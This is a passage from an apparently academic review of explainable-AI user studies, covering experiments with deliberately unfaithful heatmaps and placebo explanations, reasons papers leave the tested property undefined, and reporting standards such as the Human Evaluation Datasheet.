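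The analysis also merges the two kinds of explanation that Buçinca and colleagues compared into a single effect of 0.50, which hides the difference in how well they exposed the AI's errors. Overall accuracy can hide such differences even without merging, because a method that helps people catch errors but makes them doubt correct advice could have an average effect of zero.

Two later meta-analyses also use task performance as their outcome. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, again found that people did better with an AI that provided explanations, but that the explanations were not the main reason. The effect also varied with the studies' risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in design or reporting distorted their results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, extends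 this work to 4,589 participants. Its comparison with unaided decisions, like the 0.59 in the earlier analysis, measures the combined effect of the AI's advice and its explanations.

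## Experiments with explanations known to be wrong or empty

To test whether fidelity matters to people, some researchers have shown participants deliberately wrong heatmaps or placebo explanations, which look like explanations but are empty. Comparing existing explanation methods is a poor way to test this because the methods differ in more than fidelity. Grad-CAM and LIME may differ in fidelity, but their maps also differ in detail and appearance, and any of these differences could affect how well participants predict the model's behavior.

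### Heatmaps with a known error

In the most tightly controlled of these experiments, a forward simulation study by Baer and colleagues, 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The researchers made each curve from a 200-point random walk, which moves up or down by a random amount at every point, and added a 30-point peak for Class A or a 30-point valley for Class B. The added peak or valley could be anywhere on the curve. Random walks already contain peaks and valleys of a similar size, so participants could not easily tell which one mattered without an explanation.

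The heatmaps marked the location of the feature but not its shape, so participants still had to look at the highlighted stretch and learn that a peak meant Class A. The researchers added noise to the heatmaps and smoothed them so they resembled the output of a real explanation method.

The study lowered the fidelity by moving the highlighted region sideways before drawing the heatmap. At 70% fidelity, for example, the region moved by about 9 points, so it covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered and 9 that did not. The heatmaps had the same colours and smoothness in every group and differed only in the position of the highlighted region.

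Each participant saw heatmaps of only one fidelity level. Feedback in the 20 training trials let participants work out the rule by trial and error before the 20 test trials. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

### Testing for a reduction and for its absence

A researcher who finds no significant difference between two groups can't tell from that alone whether fidelity made no difference or the study was too small to detect one. Baer and colleagues therefore ran two tests on every comparison. If Δ is the reduction in accuracy from the more faithful group to the less faithful one, they tested whether the data could rule out each of these possibilities:

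$$\text{no reduction: } \Delta \le 0 \qquad\qquad \text{large reduction: } \Delta \ge 0.10$$

The second test is a non-inferiority test, and 0.10 corresponds to two extra errors in 20 predictions. The researchers call the result a meaningful reduction if the data rule out only the first possibility, and no meaningful difference if the data rule out only the second. Ruling out both would indicate a small but detectable reduction, and ruling out neither is inconclusive.

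| Fidelity | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

| Comparison | Reduction in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | *p*, no reduction | *p*, large reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 0.066 | −0.017 to 0.148 | .059 | .206 | Inconclusive |
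| 100% to 70% | 0.146 | 0.070 to 0.222 | < .001 | .886 | Meaningful reduction |
| 100% to 55% | 0.165 | 0.090 to 0.240 | < .001 | .956 | Meaningful reduction |
| 85% to 70% | 0.081 | 0.019 to 0.142 | .006 | .267 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% to 55% | 0.019 | −0.032 to 0.070 | .232 | .001 | No meaningful difference |

Participants clearly predicted the AI less accurately at 70% or 55% fidelity than at 100%. Lowering fidelity from 100% to 85% may have reduced their correct predictions by anywhere from zero to three in 20. Calling the effect of lowering it from 85% to 70% "meaningful" slightly overstates the result, because the estimated reduction is below the researchers' own threshold of 0.10, and the data only leave open the possibility of a larger one.

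The similar accuracy at 70% and 55% is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because participants at 70% were already close to guessing. A further drop of 0.10 would have taken them to 0.444, which is worse than guessing, so the second test was almost bound to rule it out. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. A steady decline would fit about as well, since accuracy fell by similar amounts in the first two steps (0.066 and 0.081) and then had almost no room left to fall. An easier task could show whether the difference between 70% and 55% matters to people who can still learn something from the heatmap.

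The averages also hide a split between participants. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many of the others were close to guessing. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity seems to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even full fidelity was not enough for most participants to reach 16.

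### Predicting the AI, naming its rule and feeling informed

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using. Two coders counted a description as correct if it mentioned the local peaks or valleys. The number of correct descriptions, like accuracy, was much lower at 70% and 55% than at the two higher levels.

Individual participants were less consistent. Of the 23 who predicted well with fully faithful heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. At 85%, 17 people named the right rule, but only 8 of them got at least 16 predictions right. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, since a participant who wrote little more than "peaks" could count as right, and a shape can be easier to recognise than to describe. Both tasks demonstrate comprehensibility, but many of these participants would be classified differently depending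 on which one a paper reported.

Participants also rated the heatmaps on five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. Their ratings fell as fidelity fell, but less steeply than their accuracy. At 100% fidelity, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This dropped to 40% at 70% fidelity and 37% at 55% fidelity, although these two groups predicted the AI barely better than chance.

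In the group with fully faithful heatmaps, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy, from 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the statement. In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that self-ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

For the two lowest levels of fidelity, there is a simpler reason for the missing correlation. People who guess 20 times do not all get exactly 10 right, and the standard deviation of their scores from luck alone is

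$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

The observed standard deviations were 0.131 and 0.125. Most of the variation between these participants was therefore luck, which no questionnaire could have predicted. The 85% group is more informative because its scores varied much more and most correlations were still near zero. But with 51 people, a correlation of zero has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so even the contrast between the 100% and 85% groups is uncertain.

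The experiment's tight control limits how far its results generalize. The simulated AI followed one simple rule, and real explanation methods make errors other than shifting a highlight sideways. It is also unclear which real methods would count as 70% faithful on this scale, since researchers usually measure fidelity by altering the input, while the experiment measured overlap with a known region. Because the simulated AI was always right, a heatmap faithful to it also pointed to the correct evidence, but a faithful heatmap of a flawed model would not. The participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for about 12 minutes, and specialists who know their data might notice a misplaced highlight. Nobody worked without a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a 70% faithful heatmap is better or worse than none.

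### Wrong heatmaps for a real network

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested wrong explanations with a real network and a real explanation method. Their 1,058 participants, also online workers, guessed people's ages from photographs. Some saw only the photo, some also saw the network's estimate, and some saw both with one of three kinds of saliency map. The first kind came from the network and mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. The second came from another network, which the researchers had trained on photos whose background brightness indicated the person's age. The third was a random patch near the edge of the photo. The estimates always came from the same network, so the three groups that saw maps differed only in the kind of map.

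| What participants saw | Average error, in years | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 | |
| Estimate, no map | 8.4 | |
| Estimate and the network's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and another network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The AI's estimate improved people's guesses, but none of the maps made a significant further difference. The maps also did not significantly change how closely participants followed the estimate, a measure of reliance that Chu and colleagues call trust. One participant who saw random maps said the AI was bad at recognising faces, but followed its estimates because they sounded about right. Another group saw no maps, and the researchers presented the AI as a teammate called Pat, with a picture. That group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the network's own maps.

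The study does not rule out an effect of fidelity. Its sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of one year, but the difference between the network's own maps and random ones was 0.7 years, in the expected direction. The ratings are also hard to interpret because a single question covered both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable.

Fidelity had a large effect on predictions in one experiment and no detectable effect on decisions in the other. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Participants who saw the curves had little information besides the heatmap, whereas those who guessed ages had a face and an estimate and could do the task without the map.

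### Placebo explanations and trust

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said it was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

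Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a diet app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to make a meal plan for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used the details to work out calories and nutritional values, and also saw how certain its recommendations were.

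| Out of 10 participants | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The gap in trust between no explanation and a placebo is hard to attribute to chance, even with ten people in each group. The similarity between placebo and real explanations is much less certain. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad, but with groups this small, that could happen even if real explanations generally led many more people to choose it. Six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations, compared with three after placebos. Eiband and colleagues claim only that placebos may produce similar levels of perceived trust.

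The placebo for the meals was also not quite empty. It told participants that they would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Although that reason is empty, the promise of the best result may have persuaded the four people in the placebo group who chose the salad, since all of them said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. A better design would have left out the promise or made it to every group.

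Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, got a different result with 37 adolescents on a mathematics website. Students given the placebo read that the site recommended an exercise because its algorithm had calculated this. Those given the real explanation saw how many attempts they would probably need and how many their peers had needed. Trust was not significantly higher with the placebo than with no explanation on any measure, although each group had only 12 or 13 students. But students who saw the placebo accepted more recommendations than those who saw no explanation (*p* = .039), so the study would not have found a placebo effect if it had used only a questionnaire.

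The comparison between the real explanation and the placebo also depended on the measure. Students with the real explanation scored higher on a combined trust score (*p* = .013), but the placebo group tended to score higher on a single question about whether they trusted the recommendations. This may be partly because the combined score included how transparent the site seemed, which a real explanation should improve even if it does not affect trust.

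Empty explanations can also make a system look worse. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed participants explanations of an image classifier's outputs. Participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made little sense to people. The two kinds of bad explanation may have had opposite effects because a sentence that says almost nothing gives people little to disagree with, while a heatmap that marks the wrong part of a photo can look like evidence of a mistake. However, the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

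### Placebo explanations and learning

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured satisfaction and performance in the same experiment. Online workers solved up to ten practice chess puzzles, in which an AI agent recommended a move after a mistake, and then up to five test puzzles without its help. One group saw only the recommendations. Another also saw placebos such as "This move is the most advantageous", which participants already knew because the agent always recommended the best move. A third group saw explanations the researchers call actionable, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation themselves.

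They scored each puzzle by speed and number of moves:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

Every puzzle needed at least two moves. Someone who made no mistakes would therefore score 0.129 by finishing in 30 seconds and 0.102 by finishing in 48 seconds.

| | No explanation | Placebo | Actionable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
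| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In the test, participants who had seen actionable explanations did significantly better than those who had seen placebos (*p* = .024), but not significantly better than those who had seen no explanations. During practice, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations, but its score fell by 21% in the test. A researcher who measured performance only while the agent was helping would have concluded that the placebos worked.

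Satisfaction with the practice section (*p* = .504) and with the agent (*p* = .851) did not differ significantly between the three groups. Participants did not rate the actionable explanations as significantly more explanatory than the placebos. The study did not measure trust.

Shymanski and colleagues expected placebos to be more satisfying than no explanation, but the data did not support this. They also expected placebos and actionable explanations to be about equally satisfying, and they count the lack of a significant difference as support. But a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that two groups are equal, which is why the study of fidelity included a second test. Only 32 and 35 people in these two groups answered the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

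In the performance comparison, the researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants did not finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. They kept between 56% and 57% of the attempts in every group, so unequal exclusion rates are unlikely to have biased the result. A more serious problem is that the 208 remaining attempts came from only 70 people. The researchers do not mention adjusting for this, so the p-value is probably too low.

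The explanations also taught people about chess rather than about the AI. "This forks the king and rook" is a good reason to make the move, whatever calculation led the agent to recommend it. The test therefore measured how useful the explanations were for learning chess tactics, and provides no evidence about their fidelity or whether participants understood the agent.

### Choosing a comparison condition

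A study with three groups can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving something that looks like an explanation:

$$\text{real} - \text{none} = \underbrace{(\text{real} - \text{placebo})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(\text{placebo} - \text{none})}_{\text{presence}}$$

In the diet app study, ten people trusted the algorithm with real explanations, nine with placebo explanations, and two with none. Having any explanation at all accounts for seven of the eight extra people, and the content of the real explanations accounts for one. A study without the placebo group would have found the same gain of eight, and its authors might have attributed all of it to what the explanations said. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend a placebo as a baseline, possibly alongside a group with no explanation.

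It is tempting to think of a placebo as simply a stricter test than no explanation. Researchers have found the supposedly easier test hard enough, since Rong and colleagues report that studies frequently struggled to show a benefit even over no explanation. But the average scores in the chess test give

$$0.129 - 0.110 = (0.129 - 0.102) + (0.102 - 0.110) = 0.027 - 0.008$$

Here the content of the explanations seems to have helped, while the presence of an explanation seems to have done slight harm, so the comparison with no explanation understated the value of the content. The harm is small enough to be due to chance, but Shymanski and colleagues plausibly suggest that participants may have been annoyed because most of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. A placebo group experiences the same interruption, so comparing it with the group that gets real explanations removes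 the effect of the annoyance.

Researchers who use only two groups need to say which comparison they made. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), which reviews studies of sham AI systems, uses "placebo study" for a comparison between a sham and a baseline, and "placebo-controlled study" for one between a sham and a working system. In studies of explanations, the first would show the effect of having an explanation at all, and the second the effect of its content.

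The placebo also needs to resemble the real explanation in length, style and tone, or those could account for the difference. One solution is to show an explanation of a different case. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, with written explanations of a model that forecast a household's electricity use. Two language models, rather than people, read the explanations and judged how large each forecast's error was. They were correct 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with the matching explanation and 45.8% with one about another week. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively.

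Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. This is a reasonable interpretation of the averages, but the increase with the mismatched text was borderline (*p* = .051). Unlike an empty text, a text about another week makes specific claims that are wrong for the case at hand, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch and become less confident.

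When an explanation outperforms a placebo, the result shows that its content mattered, but not that it was faithful to the model. The "real" explanations in the diet app described calculations that never took place, because the app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations. An invented but informative explanation of a model could also outperform an empty one. To test whether fidelity matters, researchers need a comparison explanation that is just as detailed but wrong about the model, such as the map that Chu and colleagues took from a different network.

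## Why papers leave the property unstated

Researchers who compare real explanations with placebos or deliberately wrong ones have to decide which property they are testing before they can design the experiment. Many other authors never have to decide, and there are several possible reasons they leave the property out.

The most direct evidence for these causes would come from interviewing authors, or from comparing papers that name the property with papers that don't. Most of the causes have only weaker evidence. In the table, "documented" means someone has counted a practice or published clear cases of it. "Argued" means researchers have given reasons or described their experience, and "conjectured" means only that the idea is plausible.

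| Possible cause | Evidence that it occurs | Evidence that it makes authors leave the property out |
|---|---|---|
| Treating explainability as a single quality | Documented | Argued |
| Using the same words for different properties | Documented | Argued |
| Adding a user study to a paper about a new method | Documented | Conjectured |
| Copying protocols from earlier papers | Documented in a few cases | Conjectured |
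| Borrowing questionnaires | Documented | Conjectured |
| Review and publication incentives | Argued | Conjectured |
| Freedom to claim success on whatever improved | Conjectured | Conjectured |

### Treating explainability as a single quality

Zachary Lipton made the best-known version of this argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He argued that authors often call a model interpretable as if everyone agreed on what that meant, but they want interpretability for different reasons, such as trust, fairness or learning about causes. They also apply the word to different things, including models simple enough for a person to work through and explanations added afterwards. A researcher who thinks of explainability as one quality will see nothing missing from the question "Is this method explainable?" Suh and colleagues found some authors asking questions close to this one.

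*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the survey that Srinivas describes, in which a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what explainability was meant to achieve.

The 11% figure is very uncertain. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the error rate may be as large as the share they wanted to measure. The question was also about formal definitions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that an author can define a property well in ordinary words.

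Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model (they could choose several goals). Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute to the lack of clearly stated properties. That is probably part of the reason, but people can also know which property they want and have no good way to measure it, as often happens with fidelity.

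### The same words for different properties

Some authors name a property, but with a word that other researchers use differently, as with the two meanings of "trust". In 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to design experiments that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports that one participant, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. The count was preliminary, and the number of distinct properties must be smaller because some of the terms overlap or mean the same thing.

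Speith recommended distinguishing between understanding an explanation, an output and the model. But the seminar defined "perceived understanding" as how far users believe they understand "the model, its outputs, and the explanations", which combines all three. Even specialists who met to clarify the terms combined the three kinds of understanding, so authors with only one paragraph for their user study could surely do the same.

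The terms for fidelity are no clearer. Baer and colleagues note that different classification schemes put the same metric under different properties. They add that common metrics based on altering the input measure partly fidelity and partly how compact and complete an explanation is.

Some authors may name a property without defining it because the term is in common use and doesn't seem to need a definition. That can't explain why others name no property at all.

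### User studies in papers about a new method

Authors who develop a new method may add a small user study to show that people like it, but say little about what the study tested. Of the 52 publications on saliency maps that Müller reviewed, 48.1% had the user study as their main contribution and 51.9% added it to a technical paper. Müller also found that abstracts often did not mention the user study and almost never stated whether it measured performance, which suggests that many authors considered it a minor part of the paper.

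The split shows that add-on studies are common, but not that they are worse at naming the property. The LIME and Grad-CAM papers both introduced new methods, and both describe their experiments in detail. Müller also excluded papers that did not make clear what participants had done, and studies that collected only ratings. I would most expect the property to be missing from those studies, so even a direct comparison within this sample might understate the problem.

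Such a comparison would be fairly easy to make. Müller has published a table that describes each study on 70 variables, including the role of the user study. Someone could add a column for whether each paper names the property.

### Copied protocols

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, complain that researchers adopted user studies rapidly and without clear guidelines. They write that researchers therefore tend to reuse "(questionable) user study protocols" or invent ad hoc ones. They give no count or examples, and since every protocol is either reused or new, it is hard to imagine evidence against the claim.

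Grad-CAM's test of trust borrowed LIME's side-by-side format, and later researchers kept the format but changed the question. Readers who recognise the format could easily assume that these studies tested the same property.

Copying can also make studies easier to compare. Schoenegger and colleagues adapted Hase and Bansal's forward simulation design, so both studies measure how explanations changed participants' ability to predict a model's outputs. Copying becomes a problem when authors don't consider what the task's designers wanted to learn from it.

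### Borrowed questionnaires

Authors who use a published questionnaire don't have to write their own questions, and they may assume that its designers have already established what it measures. For example, they may assume this of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale because its designers, Hoffman and colleagues, describe how they tested it.

They began with nine statements, such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works is satisfying." At a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 35 people judged whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Only three of them identified as psychologists. If *p* is the share of judgements that were "essential" or "useful", the content validity ratio is

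$$\text{CVR} = 2p - 1$$

The average ratios for four groups of raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, so 72% to 80% of the judgements were favourable. Hoffman and colleagues cite a minimum of 0.50, which two groups fell below, but considered the results good enough for a sample of this size. Charles Lawshe's standard version of the ratio counts only "essential" judgements and would probably have been lower.

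They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement meant dissatisfaction, so a participant who agrees with all the remaining statements gets the highest possible satisfaction score.

Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, a high value for this measure of how consistently people respond to the items of a scale. But the only responses they had described by that point were the 35 people's judgements of whether the statements were needed. If they calculated alpha from those judgements, it does not show that users who rate an explanation answer the items consistently. The value is also inconsistent with the average correlation of 0.71 that they report between items, which would give an alpha of about 0.95 for eight items.

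In another test, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. Experts had written good versions, and the researchers had written bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed significance with so few people (*p* < .08). The eight five-point items used in later studies add up to at most 40, so this test must have used more items or a wider range of answers.

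Hoffman and colleagues call this a test of discriminant validity and conclude that the scale is valid. Psychologists usually use that term for evidence that a scale does not simply measure a related property. To show this, researchers would have to give the same people separate measures of trust, usefulness and understanding, and show that satisfaction differs from them. Neither of the two tests included this comparison, which a reader would need to see before accepting "satisfaction" as the name of the property.

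*Measures for explainable AI*, the 2023 article, is more cautious. It reports that the designers evaluated their measures only in "small-scale, targeted studies" and would welcome more psychometric research. It also mentions that later work has validated some measures, but gives no details. I would therefore call the scale partly tested, since the early work provides some evidence for it but far too little to call it validated.

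Later authors have also changed the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses eight items reworded to refer to "the trained model", and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) refers to "the machine learner". These changes are harmless, because the original has a blank for the name of the system. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses a similar list of questions that focuses more narrowly on the feeling of satisfaction. That may be an improvement, but the tests of the original scale then provide little evidence about the new list.

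Researchers also disagree about what the items measure. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists the scale as a measure of satisfaction, while Baer and colleagues adapted five of its statements to measure self-reported understanding. Both uses are defensible, since Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the feeling of understanding. Stumpf and colleagues note that researchers have neglected scales devoted to self-reported understanding, so there may also be few alternatives. If a paper gives only the scale's name, readers have to guess which property the scale was meant to measure.

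### Review and publication incentives

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the experience of an Oregon State University team in DARPA's explainable AI programme. The team writes that publishing culture in computer science often discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain no new method.

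This is one team's account, and it mainly explains why such studies are rare, but it could also help explain the vagueness. If nobody is likely to repeat a user study or combine it with others, its authors lose little by leaving the property undefined.

The team's experience suggests a less obvious incentive, which is to avoid criticism from reviewers. Of the several functional metrics the team proposed, reviewers most criticized the one for "locality", which measured how few parts of a bird each feature in the explanations covered. They asked whether explanations ought to be local at all, and why each feature covered about seven of the 15 parts. These questions were reasonable, but reviewers could ask them only because the team had said exactly what it was measuring. Authors who report that participants preferred their method give reviewers much less to object to.

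One manuscript can't show that reviewers generally discourage precision. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that reviewers should treat a well-formulated problem and a well-designed evaluation as contributions in their own right, which implies that many currently do not. Their paper gives no data on reviews, but ICLR, one of the conferences in their survey, publishes its reviews, so researchers could count how often reviewers ask what a user study measured.

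### Claiming success on whatever improved

If authors promise only to test whether an explanation is "better", they can claim success on whichever measure improves. Suppose that they record five unrelated measures, that the explanations affect none of them, and that each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance of at least one improvement is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

If one property and one measure had been chosen in advance, the chance of a false positive would have been 5%. For measures that tend to rise and fall together, the chance would be between 5% and the figure for independent measures.

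In *Measurement Schmeasurement* (2020), the psychologists Jessica Flake and Eiko Fried use the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions about measurement that give readers reason to doubt a study's conclusions. Authors might fail to define the property, alter a questionnaire without saying so, or choose how to score it after seeing the results. They may do this without intending to deceive anyone. Flake and Fried are especially concerned about missing information, because readers cannot judge a decision that authors do not report.

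Some of these practices clearly occur in explanation research. For example, Suh and colleagues found studies that asked about explainability without defining it. Altered questionnaires are also easy to find, although the three studies that adapted the satisfaction scale either print their items or describe the change, so readers can judge the result.

It is much harder to show that authors choose a property after seeing which measure improved. Researchers would need a record of what the authors had planned, and Babakov and colleagues found no preregistered plan in any of the 42 medical papers they examined. Without such plans, misconduct is very difficult to detect, though their absence is not evidence of it.

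When Ooge and colleagues tested placebo explanations, students accepted more recommendations but did not report significantly more trust. Ooge and colleagues reported both results, but an author who had promised only to test "trust" could have reported either one alone. Baer and colleagues went further and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They also labelled their analysis of participants' ratings as exploratory, so readers can tell that the main outcome was always how well people predicted the AI.

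### When it is reasonable to leave the property open

Researchers who are still looking for the property have a good reason not to name it. A team with a new kind of explanation may not know whether people will use it to understand the model, to check its answers or for something the team never considered. If the team commits to forward simulation too early, it may get a clear result about a property that has little to do with how people use the explanation.

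Exploratory work has already helped identify properties in this field. Hoffman and colleagues say their own empirical work led them to distinguish the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Müller found that sorting studies by task was not enough, because the same task could make different mental demands on participants, and derived further categories from the studies themselves.

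Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a similar defence of developing methods before definitions, which is that deep learning advanced largely by trial and error, with theory following, so perhaps explainability can too. They reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy improving, while explainability has no such clear sign of progress. This is a good reply, and it applies to user studies too. If more participants call the latest explanation "better", researchers can't tell whether they have made progress until they know what participants meant.

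Leaving the property open is therefore reasonable when a study is designed to find out what participants meant. Interviews, open questions and think-aloud sessions suit this purpose because they record people's reasons. In the meals study, for example, the think-aloud sessions gave Buçinca and colleagues a hypothesis about attention that a later experiment could test. A single rating from 1 to 5 leaves out those reasons, even when it is called exploratory.

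The defence also depends on what the authors conclude. They can report which explanation participants preferred and the reasons they gave. To claim that their method is more understandable, they need to test comprehensibility, preferably with new participants, because the people whose comments suggested the property will probably seem to confirm it. Even in early work, authors can say in a sentence that they had no particular property in mind, so that later reviewers do not count the result as evidence about trust or understanding.

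## How text generation and clinical trials set their reporting rules

Explanation researchers have published results without making clear what they measured. Researchers who asked people to judge computer-generated text did the same for decades, and medical researchers often changed what they were measuring partway through a trial. Both fields responded with lists of facts that authors should report. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether such a list would help explanation research.

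### Missing definitions in studies of generated text

In a typical study of generated text, people rate weather reports or summaries for a quality such as fluency. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) searched all 578 papers from the main specialist conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019, and found 165 in which people had evaluated the texts. Those papers contained 478 evaluations, each covering one quality, or "criterion". A criterion plays the same role as a property in an explanation study.

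| What the paper left out | Evaluations out of 478 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the criterion | 98 | 21% |
| A definition of the criterion | 279 | 58% |
| The question or prompt that participants saw | 311 | 65% |

Text generation papers usually named the criterion they evaluated but didn't define it, and most also left out the question they asked evaluators, which could have made the meaning clear. Nobody seems to have counted how often explanation studies omit the same details.

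Howcroft and colleagues report in their results that just over half of the papers define none of their criteria, but in their conclusion they say that about two-thirds lack definitions. Both figures could be right if the second includes papers that define only some of their criteria, but Howcroft and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### One name with up to 15 meanings

The papers used 204 different names for their criteria. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to test, using the papers' definitions and questions where available, and found 71 distinct criteria. Some authors used different names for the same criterion, and others used the same name for different ones.

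"Fluency" had the most meanings, with 15. Some authors used it for grammaticality, some for readability and some for how human the text seemed. "Readability" had 10 meanings and "coherence" had 8. The count for fluency is slightly inflated because the published list repeats one entry, and about half of the entries are combinations, such as fluency together with readability. The list still includes seven single criteria, so a reader comparing two fluency scores could easily be comparing grammaticality with readability.

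The questions often mixed criteria. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 that covered at least two, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. Participants can weigh the criteria differently, as could the doctors who had to say whether an explanation was "clear and reasonable".

The count of 71 criteria is much less certain than the counts of missing information, because the reviewers often disagreed about what each evaluation had tested. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When nine of them separately classified the same set of papers, alpha for the criterion was only 0.12. It rose to 0.19 when they worked in pairs and discussed each case, and reached 0.25 among the five reviewers who agreed best with everyone else. Those five agreed much better on more concrete facts, such as the type of data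 collected, where alpha was 0.73.

Some of the 15 meanings of fluency may therefore reflect differences between reviewers rather than between authors. If one reviewer reads a vague definition as grammaticality and another reads it as general good form, the list gains an extra meaning. Howcroft and colleagues note that their scoring was strict when reviewers assigned several criteria to one name. They improved their guidelines before the final round but report no further test of agreement.

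The low agreement is also a finding. The reviewers specialized in text generation, worked from written guidelines, and spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper. If they could not agree on what an evaluation had tested, an ordinary reader is unlikely to be able to tell. Reviewers who sort explanation studies by property face the same difficulty, so they should report their agreement on the property separately from their agreement on easier questions such as sample size.

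### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Howcroft and colleagues recommended that every paper describe the system's task, inputs and outputs, and name and define each criterion. Authors should also say how they collected responses and print the exact instructions and questions.

The following year, *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) turned these recommendations into a form, usually called HEDS. Researchers complete one form per experiment, with a separate set of questions for each criterion. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) revised the form after several years of use, splitting questions that had asked for several facts at once and replacing the original online form with a tool that flags blank answers.

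The questions about each criterion are the most relevant part for explanation research. Researchers must first classify the criterion in three ways:

- whether it concerns correctness, where an output can be fully right, or goodness, where one can only say which of two outputs is better, or a feature such as specificity that may be good or bad depending on the purpose;
- whether it concerns the form of the output, its content or both;
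- whether people judge the output in its own right, against the input or against something outside the system.

They then copy out the name, definition and exact question that participants saw. They also describe the rating scale, how they combined the answers and how well participants agreed.

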